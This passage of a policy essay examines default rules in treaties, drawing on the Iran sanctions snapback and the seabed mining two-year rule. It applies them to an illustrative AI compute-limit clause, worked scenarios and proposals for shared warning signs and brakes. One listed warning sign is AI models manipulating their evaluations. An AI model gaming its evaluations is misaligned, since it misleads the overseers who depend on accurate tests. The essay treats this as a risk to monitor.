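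On 19 September the Council rejected continued sanctions relief for Iran, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, by the same margin, it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reports that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

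Opponents of the snapback mostly argued that the three European governments had no right to use it, not that Iran had kept to the limits. In letters summarised in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), Iran said the three governments had broken their own commitments, and Russia said the participants had never agreed to start the dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started it in January 2020. The United States had also tried to use the snapback in 2020, but other Council members widely dismissed the attempt because the United States had left the deal two years earlier.

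If a default takes effect automatically, the losing side will look for faults in the procedure. An AI agreement should therefore state whether a party that is itself in breach may complain, and who confirms that each stage is complete.

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the resolution expired on schedule and that no sanctions remain. Britain says the sanctions still bind every UN member. The default restored the sanctions, but the Council still had to appoint people to monitor them. By September 2026 the sanctions committee had no chair, and Russia and China had rejected all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel. On 17 September they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members supported it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). One remaining option is a monitoring team outside the Council, according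 to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

A default in an AI agreement should therefore cover the inspectors as well as the limit. Existing inspectors and their budget could stay in place until the parties agree on replacements.

### The seabed two-year rule

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Under a 1994 agreement, a state that intends to apply for a mining permit can require the Authority's Council to finish its mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and receives an application, it "shall nonetheless consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan, in the wording reported by Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023).

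The Pacific island state of Nauru gave notice on 25 June 2021, and the two-year countdown began on 9 July, according to *Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining* (2022). Nauru was acting for Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of The Metals Company.

The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without regulations. The Council then adopted a decision on how to interpret the rule and reiterated that commercial mining should not begin without regulations. Mining Weekly's *Deep-sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations* reports that the Council set 2025 as its new target, but that members disagreed about whether they had to act on an application in the meantime. The Council missed that target too. The Authority's 2026 session also ended without regulations, and more than 45 states now support a moratorium, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

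The deadline was supposed to discourage opponents of mining from delaying, since mining might otherwise go ahead without the rules they wanted. But the wording let them argue that the Council could consider a mining plan and still reject it. The default also required a decision from the body that had missed the deadline, whereas the snapback needed no further vote. No company appears to have submitted a mining plan under the rule, so nobody has tested what it requires.

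TMC has since looked for a way around the Authority. The United States never joined the treaty that created it, and an April 2025 executive order directed American agencies to speed up mining permits, including for international waters (The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026)). TMC's American subsidiary has applied for a permit but had not received it by mid-August 2026 (Perera's *The Ore Without a Common Court* (2026)). A developer that tired of waiting for an AI agreement's members to decide could similarly move to a country outside the agreement.

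The Authority is now investigating whether two TMC subsidiaries helped with the American application. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which in July 2026 ordered it to follow due process while the case continues. TMC (2026), which welcomed the order, reports that the judges found the companies' rights plausible and saw an imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to them. The Chamber has not yet decided who is right. An AI panel considering interim measures could similarly ask whether a danger is plausible and could do irreparable harm before the panel finishes its work.

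### Who gains from delay

| If the parties cannot agree | Who gains from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The old limit stays | A state whose laboratory has found a better method | The limit no longer restricts much |
| The limit loosens or lapses | A state that wants to train larger models | A race starts while trust is low |
| The limit tightens | A state that is behind its rivals | A false alarm blocks harmless work |

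A default that loosens the limit is the worst choice for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous AI, because any member could end the restriction by refusing to compromise.

A tighter limit is the safest default after a capability surprise. However, a state that is behind could raise a doubtful alarm and then make the talks fail, because a tighter limit would hold back its rivals more than itself. The parties could reduce this temptation by letting the tighter limit expire after six months unless the panel renews its finding.

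Governments could also choose a default that hurts everyone, such as a pause in all large training runs until they agree. Every government would then have a reason to settle, but the one least harmed by waiting would get the better deal.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers, for an agreement with a compute limit of 10^24 FLOP.

> Any party or the technical panel may give notice that (a) a model trained below the compute limit has passed an agreed dangerous-capability test, (b) a new method has cut the compute needed for a given capability to a fifth or less, or (c) a state outside the agreement is training a model above the limit. From the day of notice until day 45, the parties shall prevent the release or further training of any model named under (a), and the use of any method named under (b) in runs above a tenth of the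 limit. The panel shall rule by day 30 on whether the event has probably occurred. If it does not confirm the event, these restrictions end. On day 45, the limit falls to half the compute used to train the model if the panel has confirmed (a), or by the factor the panel has measured if it has confirmed (b). The parties may agree on a different limit at any time. If the panel confirms (c), any party may train up to the other state's estimated level from day 60, for six months and under inspection.

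The table applies the clause to three invented events.

| Day | A model passes the test | A published method cuts training cost tenfold | Intelligence suggests a secret project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The panel gives notice that a model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP can attack power grids | A member gives notice two days after a university publishes the method and its code | State A gives notice about state C, an outsider. It shares satellite photographs but withholds an intercepted message |
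| 1 | The laboratory stops training the model and postpones its release | Members ban runs above 10^23 FLOP that use the method | Nothing changes for C |
| 10 | The laboratory's government disputes the harness, so the panel repeats the test with the laboratory's own | The panel trains models with the old and new methods to compare them | C refuses to answer the panel's questions |
| 30 | The panel confirms the result | The panel measures a sixfold saving in compute and confirms the event | The panel cannot tell what C is training and does not confirm the event |
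| 45 | The limit falls to 3 × 10^23 FLOP | The limit falls to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | The old limit still applies |

#### The model that passes the test

The clause works best here because the panel has the model and can repeat the test. The laboratory's government cannot keep the old limit by stalling.

But the restrictions on the model end on day 45, so the laboratory could release it the next day. This is a serious mistake, and the agreement should keep the restrictions in place until the panel approves the model's safeguards. The new limit would also help only briefly. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers could train an equally capable model under the limit after about seven and a half months, or after three months if efficiency grows sixteenfold a year.

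The clause would do nothing about a model that its developer never submitted for testing, or one that somebody had already stolen.

#### The published method

The panel measures a sixfold saving in compute instead of a tenfold one because the rest of the cost reduction comes from cheaper chips. It can do this quickly because a run of 10^23 FLOP takes little more than a day on a thousand H100 chips at full speed. The panel has not tested the saving at 10^24 FLOP, where it may be larger or smaller.

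Lowering the limit restrains developers that inspectors already monitor, but anyone can download the method. Someone with sixteen H100s, too few to require declaration under the MIRI draft, could use it to train a model in about four months instead of two years. The clause should therefore also require states to declare smaller groups of chips. Even then, inspectors would need time to find these groups, and states outside the agreement could use the method freely.

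#### The suspected project

If A is wrong about C, the clause has prevented an unjustified escape. If A is right, C has gained a month and learned that somebody is watching it. On day 30 the panel can't tell whether A is right, and A may decide to withdraw or cheat.

The panel needs a third possible ruling for cases it cannot resolve. Under this ruling, members could prepare for larger training runs but not start them, and the panel would review the evidence again every 30 days. A could also show the intercepted message to a few panel members in confidence. The clause would work much better if C belonged to the agreement, because inspectors could then visit the suspected site.

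### The race during the notice period

Every developer learns from a notice that the limit may soon fall. In the first event, paragraph 2 stops work only on the model named in the notice. Another laboratory with a thousand H100s could complete three runs at the old limit before day 45, and it would keep the resulting models.

The parties could prevent this by pausing all new runs above the likely new limit from the day of notice. But if any party could stop everyone's training for 45 days just by making an accusation, some would do so to hurt a rival. A reasonable compromise would be to let only the panel order a general pause, and only after at least one test had supported the notice.

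The race would be more dangerous if the panel confirmed C's project. Members would have to wait until day 60 to train above the old limit, and any of them could gain a lead by starting secretly on day 30. Suppose a state gains 5 by starting early if nobody notices and loses 8 if somebody does. It will start early if it thinks the chance of detection is below 38%. If it suspects that another member has already started, it will worry more about falling behind. If that raises the gain from an undetected early start to 10, the state will start early unless it thinks the chance of detection is above 56%.

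Inspections should therefore become more frequent as soon as a party gives notice. Inspectors could stay at the largest data centres throughout the waiting period, and a state that started early could lose its right to suspend the limit.

### Shared warning signs and enforceable brakes

Parties could avoid some of these problems by acting before a dangerous model exists. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, suggests this for the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they should not negotiate how fast AI may advance, but when to brake. Her warning signs include:

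- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in the use of compute;
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards were improving, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching it. In the first event above, the laboratory might have stopped before building a model that could attack power grids, so nobody would have needed to lock that model up.

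These warning signs would need numbers before they could serve as triggers. For example, compute for the largest training runs already grows about fivefold a year, so "unusual" growth would have to be considerably faster. The comparison with safeguards is harder to quantify because there is no accepted measure of how quickly safeguards improve. Acting earlier also means acting on weaker evidence, so the brake should be easy to release if the warning proves false.

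Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants to make cheating so easy to detect, and so damaging to the cheater, that complying is the rational choice even for governments that distrust each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, and Wagman thinks they could provide part of the technical infrastructure. But she points out that evaluators in American laboratories cannot tell the US government what China is doing. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but China's rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express.

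Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, uses the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for penalties. The FATF sets international standards against money laundering, and Wagman once chaired its risk group. She proposes that expert panels judge whether companies and states comply. Those that do would get market access and cooperation, while the others would face rising costs.

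This would put real pressure on most countries, but it is a less convincing threat against the United States and China, the two that matter most. In 2025 FATF's blacklist contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and excluding the United States or China from a market would be far more expensive for everyone else than excluding any of those three. To address this, Wagman proposes a broad coalition, perhaps the G20, in addition to an understanding between the two powers. But both belong to the G20 and could resist penalties against themselves.

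A milder way to slow AI research might be easier to agree on. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If developers crossed one, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of such pacing outweigh its disadvantages.

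Companies could keep their staff and chips busy under this arrangement, so they would have less reason to contest a finding. But the arrangement would be harder to enforce than a pause, because inspectors can tell whether a data centre is running much more easily than they can tell what kind of research it is used for.
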